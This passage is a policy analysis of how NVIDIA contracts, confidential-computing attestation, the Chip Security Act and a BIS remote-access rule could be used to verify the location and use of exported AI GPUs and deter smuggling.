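It isn't clear exactly who has to comply. NVIDIA named no providers, though Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, suggests that the rule could affect Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius. Martin describes the rule as applying to non-US companies, while CBS News says it applies to some AI data centers outside the United States. A US company with a data center in Malaysia could be covered under the CBS description but not under Martin's. Under either description, a foreign company that runs GPUs only for its own research seems to be exempt.

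NVIDIA also gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid. It disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar. The coverage doesn't make clear whether the rule applies to chips already sold. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes a demand for more information about where providers' products are, which could include old purchases. NVIDIA could refuse to sell new GPUs to a neocloud that hasn't enrolled its old ones, but it doesn't appear to have announced such a policy.

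### What neoclouds have to turn on

The announced requirement is to use a monitoring tool. It doesn't mention confidential-computing mode, so a neocloud could install the agent on every server and still leave the mode off. Strict enforcement might even discourage use of the mode, because the agent can attest Blackwell GPUs only when the mode is off.

Neoclouds can disable the agent's attestation, and it is also uncertain whether they must leave it on. An auditor who wanted signed evidence of identity would need NVIDIA to require neoclouds to leave attestation on as well as install the agent.

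Owners of Hopper GPUs could presumably comply by installing the agent, but the agent can only monitor those GPUs, not attest them. If NVIDIA or BIS required a signature from each H100, the owner would have to turn on confidential-computing mode for the check. The site visits therefore matter more for Hopper than for Blackwell.

The precedent shows NVIDIA is willing to attach conditions to how customers run GPUs after delivery. It has gone further by warning neoclouds to limit their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. But Fleet Intelligence is free and barely slows a server, while the mode can noticeably reduce the server's output. Moran reports that shares in IREN and Nebius rose about 9% after the announcement. Other news might explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the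 tool as a serious burden, though they might react differently to the mode.

### What NVIDIA's terms oblige a user to do

NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, a short addition to its general software licence, do not require anyone to turn the mode on (NVIDIA, 2026). They apply to companies that have already chosen to use it, and the main obligation is to pay for a licence if the use is commercial. Development use is free. NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* for its attestation services makes the same distinction, requiring a commercial licence before a company offers the software within a paid service. If NVIDIA made the mode compulsory, it would have to waive the fee for confidential computing or in effect raise the price of its GPUs.

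The other obligations mostly protect the customers of cloud providers:

- A provider that stores NVIDIA's attestation results can't alter them and still present them as NVIDIA's. It must tell customers promptly when NVIDIA revokes a result, and publish how often it refreshes its copies.
- A provider can't prevent its customers from using NVIDIA's confidential-computing software and services directly from NVIDIA. A customer can therefore go to NVIDIA for verification and doesn't have to accept the provider's word.
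- A provider must keep records of commercial use during the subscription and for three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor can inspect them, normally at most once a year.

A customer might argue that a provider who leaves the mode off is indirectly blocking its use, which the second of these rules forbids. That argument seems weak, because the rule concerns access to NVIDIA's software and services and doesn't mention the GPU's settings.

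The terms also let NVIDIA collect the customer's internet address and the certificates that identify each GPU, but only for running the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting. NVIDIA must delete the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes. Export enforcement isn't on the list, so NVIDIA would probably want to change the wording before it gave a regulator routine access. The terms also mention collecting the GPU's identity "key pair", which would alarm a foreign government if it included the private key. It presumably means only the public key, because the private key is never supposed to leave the chip.

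NVIDIA could amend its confidential-computing terms to require use of the mode, since product-specific terms override the general agreement where they conflict. But operators could easily avoid this requirement. The terms cover NVIDIA's attestation software and services, which are used with its data-center driver and its programming toolkit, CUDA, but the driver and CUDA have separate licences. An operator that lost its confidential-computing licence could therefore turn the mode off and keep using the GPU.

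### Other contractual levers

Before shipping any GPUs, NVIDIA could require the buyer to promise to use the mode. Because NVIDIA sells many of its GPUs through server makers and other partners, those companies would have to put the same promise in their own contracts. NVIDIA has influence over these companies. It reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

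At least one seller would accept such terms for Fleet Intelligence. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would agree to implement the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. But he worried that new compliance rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks.

The driver's licence would be a better place than the confidential-computing terms for a duty to enable the mode, since a GPU can't do useful work without a driver. NVIDIA's general software agreement (NVIDIA, 2026) already has the kinds of clause this would need. Customers may not disable security mechanisms in the software, and they must place terms at least as protective on their own users. NVIDIA can end the agreement if a customer materially breaches it, or if NVIDIA reasonably judges that it must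 do so to comply with the law. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy its copies.

Similar clauses in the licence for NVIDIA's driver would still be slow to enforce. Under the general agreement, a customer has 30 days to correct most breaches. An operator caught with the mode off could finish a month of prohibited training before turning it back on, and would then be in compliance. Ending the licence doesn't delete the software, so NVIDIA might have to sue. A foreign operator could ignore a judgment from a California court.

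NVIDIA could withhold technical support and updates from operators that leave the mode off. This would hurt a company that needed a new driver to run the latest AI software. But the general agreement lets customers decline updates. An operator that could manage with old versions would lose little, and it would stay on firmware with known flaws.

NVIDIA could use cloud-partner status to reward providers that offer the mode. Approved partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Before the November announcement, Bloomberg reported that new partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to get this status, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA hadn't clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep theirs. If a provider stopped offering the mode, NVIDIA could withdraw the status without having to prove a breach of contract.

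### How much leverage future sales provide

A threat to withhold new GPUs works only on companies that want more. Suppose an operator has *N* GPUs and wants to buy another *M*. NVIDIA will sell them only if the operator runs its whole fleet in the mode, which reduces output by a fraction *c*. If the operator accepts, its output is equivalent to (*N* + *M*)(1 − *c*) unprotected GPUs. If it refuses, it keeps the output of *N*. Accepting gives more output when

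*M*/*N* > *c*/(1 − *c*)

The order therefore has to add more GPUs than are needed to offset the slowdown, which means enlarging the fleet by more than about 3% for well-adapted inference and 13% in the earlier training example. These are minimums, because the operator also has to pay for the new GPUs and might be able to buy a competitor's chips instead.

A fast-growing neocloud that mainly serves trained models would therefore have good reason to accept the condition, while a company that had finished expanding would not. Large training clusters are the hardest case, because the mode blocks their direct network transfers. NVIDIA could limit the condition to the new GPUs, which would make almost any buyer more likely to accept it, but it would then not cover GPUs already in use.

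### Second-hand and diverted chips

A sales contract binds the companies that sign it, so if the first buyer resells its servers, the new owner hasn't promised NVIDIA anything. A resale clause could require the first buyer to get NVIDIA's approval and put the same conditions in the new contract. But if the first buyer ignored the clause, NVIDIA's claim would usually be against that company, and the new owner would keep the GPUs. US patent law wouldn't help much, since the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a seller can't use its patents to enforce resale restrictions on a product it has sold.

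NVIDIA could also use its software licences to require the mode when chips are resold. Its general agreement doesn't let customers transfer their licences without written permission, so a second-hand owner that wanted the licensed software would need its own agreement, which could include the condition. An owner content with a copy of the driver and no support could avoid asking for one.

| Lever | Company that buys from NVIDIA or its partners | Second-hand owner | Operator of smuggled GPUs |
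|---|---|---|---|
| Sales terms | Binding | Only if the reseller passes them on | No practical effect |
| Software licence | Binding, but slow to enforce | Possible when it needs a new licence | Little effect, because it can use copies |
| Support and updates | Useful if it needs them | Useful if it needs them | Weak |
| Cloud-partner status | Strong for providers that want more GPUs | Only if it wants to become a partner | None |
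| Resale clause | Makes it liable for an improper resale | Indirect | Indirect, through the company that diverted the GPUs |

A purchase condition would be hard to enforce on smuggled GPUs, as a recent case shows. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. If the Malaysian customer had signed a contract requiring the mode, NVIDIA could have taken action against it and refused to sell it more. But whoever ran the servers in Shanghai could still have left the mode off.

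The contract might still have helped reveal the diversion earlier. If the customer had agreed to regular signed checks, the missing replies would have given NVIDIA a reason to visit the site. Those checks wouldn't have needed the mode, because the GPUs were Blackwell.

To force the mode on in a smuggled GPU, NVIDIA would need firmware that would not run without it and a way to install that firmware on the chip. In August 2025 NVIDIA said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). NVIDIA might well object on similar grounds to firmware that required the mode, even if the requirement was public and so not a secret backdoor. In the general agreement, NVIDIA also warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid software has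 no malicious code that would disable the software, and customers might dispute whether this kind of lock was compatible with that warranty.

### Withholding a model's keys

A model developer can give operators a reason to enable the mode. Suppose a bank wants to run a proprietary AI model in its own data center so that its customers' records never leave the building, but the developer doesn't want the bank's administrators to copy the weights. NVIDIA has a reference design for this situation, in which the developer releases the model's decryption key only to a server that passes attestation.

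1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the bank stores the encrypted model.
2. The bank turns on confidential-computing mode and starts a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the server.
3. A verifier checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements of the CVM. NVIDIA describes its own attestation service doing this.
4. A key-release service compares the result with a policy that identifies the approved software and model.
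5. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the CVM, which decrypts the weights. If the mode is off, the bank has a large file it can't read.

The design needs regular maintenance. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires someone to confirm, after any update to the firmware, host kernel or driver, that the new combination is supported, and to update the reference values before the service releases any more production keys. Each new model version needs its own policy entry, and the model's provider controls the retirement of old keys. After changing the verifier or the key service, the operator has to test that good evidence passes and bad evidence fails.

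NVIDIA also includes an emergency procedure for stopping key release, even to approved workloads. It requires a record of who stopped the release, why, what this affected and how to approve a restart. The procedure resembles the expiring licences that some governance proposals would attach to chips, except that it controls access to a model and needs no new GPU firmware.

After the release of keys stops, a server that already has one could keep running the model until its next restart. The developer could write its software to request renewed permission every day and delete the weights if permission wasn't granted. Since the attestation covers that software, the bank couldn't get a key at the next startup if it removed the daily check.

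### The developer's incentive and the seller's mandate

Key release is much easier to enforce than a purchase condition. An operator that is bound by contract but gains nothing from the mode can turn it off between inspections and recover the output lost to it. Turning the mode off also resets the GPU and erases the model from its memory. If the operator needs a developer's key to reload the model, it has to pass attestation again, so protecting that model doesn't require contract audits or surprise checks.

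The same method works on second-hand GPUs, because the new owner needs the key as much as the first one did. It can also exclude smuggled GPUs, but an ordinary check is not enough, because a smuggled H100 is still a genuine NVIDIA chip and would pass with the right firmware. The developer would have to compare its device identifier with a list of approved chips, or NVIDIA would have to revoke its certificate. Revocation affects only operators who need to attest, so this is one of the few situations in which it would hinder a smuggler.

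But key release covers far fewer workloads than a seller's mandate could. An operator doesn't need anyone's permission to run a model with openly published weights or to train its own. A developer that owns its data center already has its own weights and keys. These cases include the companies and training runs that many governance proposals mainly target, and a developer's self-interest provides no check on them.

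The developer also chooses the policy. It wants to know that the firmware is genuine, the mode is on and the approved software is running, as would a regulator. A regulator might also want the software to log requests or block certain uses, but the developer has no commercial reason to add those features unless its customers ask for them. The developer might also accept weaker protection if a competitor were willing to supply a similar model without attestation.

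A modest purchase condition could support this market without making every operator run a slower server. NVIDIA could require large buyers to choose CPUs that can run a CVM, install firmware recent enough for the mode, and show once, before using the server, that the mode works. Buyers could then leave the mode off until a model developer or a regulator needed it. Some owners of early H100 servers might have to replace their CPUs to comply with a later rule requiring the mode, but these buyers would not.

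## Could the mode be made a condition of export?

The US government could probably require confidential-computing mode in individual export licences, but neither of its newest measures does so. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders were about to add to the annual defence bill in early December 2026, would require some way of detecting smuggled chips, but on-site audits could be enough. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, concerns who rents the chips. A licence condition requiring GPUs to answer signed requests would suit the Act better than one requiring the mode, because Blackwell GPUs can answer these requests with the mode off.

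### What the Chip Security Act would require

The latest public text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

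The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The definition lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations from a US-based company, its subsidiary or another company the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips
- location checks that use pings between the chip and a trusted landmark server
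- any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern.

In the second option, an attestation is a statement by a company. For example, an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could comply by certifying that it had kept secure control of its GPUs, without providing signed reports from them.

The Secretary chooses among these options and can vary the requirements by region and company. The choice must be consistent with recommendations that Commerce sends to Congress within 210 days, and must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. That wording favours methods that already work. NVIDIA's tools can already get a signed reply from a Blackwell GPU with the mode off, so a check built on them would probably qualify. A check that needed new Hopper firmware,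 which NVIDIA might not write until 2027, would be less likely to qualify.

If the Act became law in December 2026, the recommendations would be due in July 2027, proposed regulations in September and a final rule in December. A year after that, Commerce would have to report on possible improvements, such as better protection against tampering. Commerce could require these improvements within two years of completing its assessment, but wouldn't have to. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them.

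The June text also bars interpreting the Act as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The same applies to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

### From May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and eight House members introduced their version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce a 180-day deadline and required location verification on every covered chip before export. A July redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and added audits and company certifications as options.

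The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga offered the June version as an amendment to the House defence bill, and the Senate then included a companion version in its own defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026).

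On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Her sources expected the text within days and described the changes to the chip measures as minimal. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. Until the final text appears, the June version is the best guide to the details.

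The bill became more flexible as it moved through Congress.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Requirement | Location verification | A choice of mechanisms, "to the maximum extent practicable" | A choice of mechanisms, consistent with Commerce's recommendations |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
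| Later improvements, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

More important for confidential-computing mode, the June 2026 text omits the May 2025 instruction for Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would still have to study any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, which could include the mode. But the requirement itself concerns a chip's location and does not cover what the chip computes.

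### Chips already abroad

The Act's main requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. If a Malaysian company installed 1,000 H100s in 2024 and still uses them for the same purpose, the Act wouldn't require it to add a mechanism. If the company sold them to another Malaysian company, Commerce could require a mechanism as part of the sale, because US export law defines a change of end user or end use within one foreign country as an in-country transfer.

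Commerce would also gain the power to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", and to keep a record of where it is and who uses it. These powers seem to cover the Malaysian company's H100s. But the power to demand information for the record applies to people who deal with chips "being exported", re-exported or transferred. An owner who had done none of these recently might argue that it didn't have to answer.

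The record is optional. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

The Act doesn't apply to chips in the United States, so even a strict version would not cover the American data centers of companies that train some of the largest models.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, addressed this with an interim final rule in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another listed country.

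The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a job between linked buildings.

Unlike the Chip Security Act's main requirement, this rule can apply to installed chips that stay with their owner. If a foreign data center starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, its operator has to get authorization from BIS, even if the chips arrived earlier. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

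BIS may not have the legal authority for this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power. It now says the ban dates from October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A court might disagree, but Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit authority.

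The rule sets a useful precedent for licence conditions because it puts duties on the companies that hold chips after export. Operators can turn confidential-computing mode on or off at any time, so a rule that bound only the exporter would have little effect on whether they use it.

### Whether either measure implies the mode

The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't mention confidential computing, and the law firms' summaries of the remote-access rule don't describe a requirement to enable it. Under that rule, exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that data centers make on their customers, including who owns or controls those customers. Confidential-computing mode wouldn't provide this information, because a GPU's attestation report doesn't name the customer.

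The Act could still lead some operators to use the mode. If Commerce chose pings and required the GPU itself to sign the reply, a Hopper GPU such as the H100 would have to enter the mode for each check, because NVIDIA's tools can't attest it otherwise. A Blackwell GPU could sign without entering the mode. Commerce could also accept an unsigned reply from software on the host, which wouldn't require the mode but would be much weaker evidence.

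Some supporters of the bill expect the checks to use confidential computing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* recommends pings "within existing confidential computing environments" as a cheap deterrent. That recommendation makes sense for Hopper, but a regulation that copied its wording could require Blackwell owners to turn on a mode they don't need.

### Three possible licence conditions

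Commerce could attach conditions to export licences with or without the new Act, which leaves its existing enforcement powers in place. Those conditions could require a GPU to be capable of attestation, to respond to attestation requests, or to run in confidential-computing mode.

| Condition | GPUs that could comply | How Commerce would detect a breach | If a GPU goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be capable of attestation | Hopper, using the mode; Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with the mode off | Tests before export | No breach, because the condition applies only at export |
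| Must answer attestation requests | Blackwell and Vera Rubin, with the mode off; Hopper, by entering the mode for each check | A missing, late or invalid reply | The operator has to explain, and an inspection may follow |
| Must run in the mode | Hopper and HGX Blackwell servers with suitable CPUs; Vera Rubin racks, as advertised; GB200 and GB300 unconfirmed | Surprise checks through the confidential virtual machine (CVM) | The same, but the cause is harder to identify |

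Commerce could require that exported chips be capable of attestation. This would cost almost nothing, since NVIDIA already builds the signing key into its GPUs. To check this, Commerce could test a few samples of each product. Ampere GPUs would probably fail, because their version of attestation was only a proof of concept.

Commerce could make the condition more useful by applying it to whole servers. The Act excludes CPUs sold separately but covers computers that contain controlled chips, so a licence could require a suitable CPU and recent firmware. NVIDIA could require the same in its sales contracts. But the condition would not show where a server went after export.

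Requiring the GPU to answer requests as a condition of export would turn its signing key into a continuing check. A landmark server would send a nonce, and the GPU would have to return a valid signature within a set time. If the reply came quickly enough, Commerce would know that the GPU was still within a certain distance of the server.

Blackwell owners could comply by keeping an agent running, without turning on the mode. For Hopper, an hour-long weekly check would make each GPU unavailable for about 0.6% of the year (52 of 8,760 hours), and the operator would have to stop the GPU's jobs each time. Servers without a suitable CPU couldn't comply. Since the Act allows other mechanisms, Commerce could use audits for those servers and all Hopper GPUs, and signed replies for Blackwell.

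Requiring the chips to run in confidential-computing mode would add little to the search for smuggled chips. It would be useful mainly if the licence also restricted what the chips could compute, for example by forbidding the training of models above a certain size. The licence would then need to name an approved program.

Breaches would also be harder to detect, because Commerce would need regular evidence from inside the CVM, which a cloud customer might control. On Blackwell, Commerce could sometimes tell a GPU with the mode off from a missing one. If the GPU stopped responding through the CVM but responded through the host's software, it was probably still there with the mode off. A Hopper GPU would not respond in either case.

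NVIDIA would have a fairly good argument that the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to make confidential-computing mode a condition of export. The mode can reduce a GPU's output and blocks the direct network transfers that large clusters use, so it arguably hinders the chip's "capability or functionality". Commerce could still try to use its older licensing powers, but NVIDIA would probably resist.

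In NVIDIA's negotiations over H200 exports to China, officials wanted sellers to know who their cloud customers were and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. NVIDIA's general counsel called the cloud-customer condition a deal-killer, and the company pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands, according to a Semafor report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). BIS said it routinely works with companies on licence conditions. Requiring confidential-computing mode could slow every exported GPU, so it would probably face at least as much opposition.

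### When a chip goes silent

A GPU that does not reply may have been smuggled, but it might also be broken, disconnected or still in its box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks provide little information while chips are in transit or storage. A licence would therefore need a deadline for the first reply and a schedule for later ones.

IAPS suggests using delay checks to find anomalies, then following up with video or on-site inspections. Video is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or fake it with AI. A licence could combine these methods.

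1. The operator has a week to restore the missing reply or explain it.
2. If the GPU is broken, the operator keeps it for inspection or provides proof that it went back to the manufacturer.
3. An inspector visits and asks to see a random sample of the GPUs that the operator has reported as broken.
4. If the operator can't produce one, the exporter reports a possible diversion to BIS, which can investigate, impose penalties or refuse further licences.

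The third step matters because an operator could report smuggled GPUs as failures. Suppose a licence covers 10,000 GPUs and 5% of them fail in a year. If the operator also smuggles out 100, it will report 600 failures instead of 500, which might not look suspicious. But if an inspector asks to see 20 of the 600, chosen at random, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will be missing.

A GPU that stopped sending pings would still work, so a smuggler could keep it offline and continue using it. As ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* notes, pings raise an alarm only after a diversion has happened and can't disable the chip. Enforcement would fall on the licensed buyer, who could face penalties and lose access to new chips.

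### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. NVIDIA had made a similar argument to congressional staff in 2025. According to Freedom Bunker, the company said that locating chips would require entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool.

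Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), he said NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment, so his account is one side's recollection of a private conversation. It also concerns only location, not whether NVIDIA could make every exported GPU run in confidential-computing mode.

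The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The Fund also cites working prototypes on H100s. NVIDIA has since told foreign neoclouds to use its own tool for verifying location.

The SIA has a stronger point about scale. A prototype on a few H100s doesn't show how often checks would fail across hundreds of thousands of GPUs behind different firewalls and networks. Trade associations want developers to validate the technology at global scale before the Act requires it. The Action Fund replies that nobody can test a system at that scale without first deploying it. Commerce could partly avoid the problem by starting in a few countries, as the Act allows, and using audits elsewhere.

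The feasibility objection would be much stronger against an export condition requiring the mode. Such a condition could fairly be called infeasible today for the GB200 and GB300, and for jobs that span several HGX servers, because NVIDIA lists no working configuration for them.

### Spoofing and backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable and could weaken security. It says an operator can easily fake a device's self-reported location. It also compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for encrypted phones that officials could unlock. Only one commercial phone used the chip.

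A signed and timed reply avoids that weakness, though it has others, such as key theft. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

The Clipper chip comparison also fits attestation less well than it fits a remote shutdown feature. A signed reply gives the verifier no access to the customer's data, and the chip already has the key it needs to sign. The agent that relays the request is a more realistic security concern, because it runs with high privileges on the host and connects to an outside server.

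Chinese officials have raised similar fears about backdoors. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. A Chinese buyer has reason to worry, since it can't inspect most of NVIDIA's firmware.

NVIDIA already publishes the agent's code and could let buyers see every message it sends, but this wouldn't settle doubts about the firmware. Confidential-computing mode wouldn't help either, because it relies on the same firmware. A buyer who distrusts the firmware might find an on-site audit more acceptable than any check through the chip.

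These fears may have little effect on sales to China in the near future. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200s there, and that the AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence package, aims to block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The fears could matter more in countries that buy American chips but don't want Washington to monitor them.

### Cost and lost sales

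According to Infobae's summary of MIT Technology Review's report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest way to comply with the Act. The alternatives Infobae lists are site inspections and sworn statements from companies. Infobae gives no prices and no cost estimate for confidential-computing mode.

Earlier figures suggest that, for a large fleet, the mode would cost more than a network of landmark servers. IAPS's highest estimate for a worldwide network was $12.5 million a year. In the training example with 1,000 GPUs, the mode cost about $3.1 million in lost computing. At that rate, the loss on about 4,000 GPUs would equal IAPS's estimate. The comparison leaves out inspections and the work of installing agents, but these would have to be very expensive to change the result.

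The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost Commerce $12 million from 2026 to 2031, including the cost of ten staff. The estimate excludes spending by chipmakers and operators. Ten people could manage a reporting system, but they couldn't inspect every foreign data center, so companies or outside auditors would have to do much of the inspection.

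Industry executives also warn that compulsory tracking would discourage exports and give Chinese competitors more of the market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Transformer reported the same concern about Huawei in September 2025, but said its chips still lagged behind NVIDIA's. If that gap closed, buyers could avoid American export conditions more easily.

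Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales by making governments more comfortable with exports. The Act calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips that have security mechanisms, which might let countries that now wait for individual licences buy chips more easily. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* excerpts an NBC News report on a letter in which six companies that track sensitive shipments say the bill would make American chip companies more competitive. The six companies might also profit from a tracking requirement.

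The June text includes a safeguard against lost sales. Commerce has to assess foreign chips every year and can waive the Act's requirements only if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers haven't dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. To issue a waiver, it also has to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

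The objection about lost sales is more serious for the mode than for pings. The mode would in effect raise the price of a GPU by 13% in the earlier training example, and by 43% with the 30% performance loss seen in some fine-tuning tests. A foreign buyer might accept a daily signature for access to better chips but refuse a condition that made those chips noticeably slower.

### Foster's licensing proposal

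Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. He had a similar idea in 2025, when Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he wanted regulators to stop improperly licensed chips from booting.

Under the Chip Security Act, a smuggled GPU that never responds can keep working while officials look for it. If a bill required the firmware to check for a valid licence, the GPU could eventually stop working even if nobody found it. Like other licences enforced by firmware, this one wouldn't need confidential-computing mode.

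It would be harder to apply to chips already abroad, because smugglers would have good reason not to install the new firmware. NVIDIA could install the firmware on new exports before shipping them, but it has publicly opposed kill switches, and the June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct Commerce to require them. Foster would therefore need Congress to go well beyond the measure it was about to add to the defence bill.

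Foster's chances may have improved. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and he told MIT Technology Review that the scandal over NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for location checks. That support might not extend to firmware that can disable a customer's chips.
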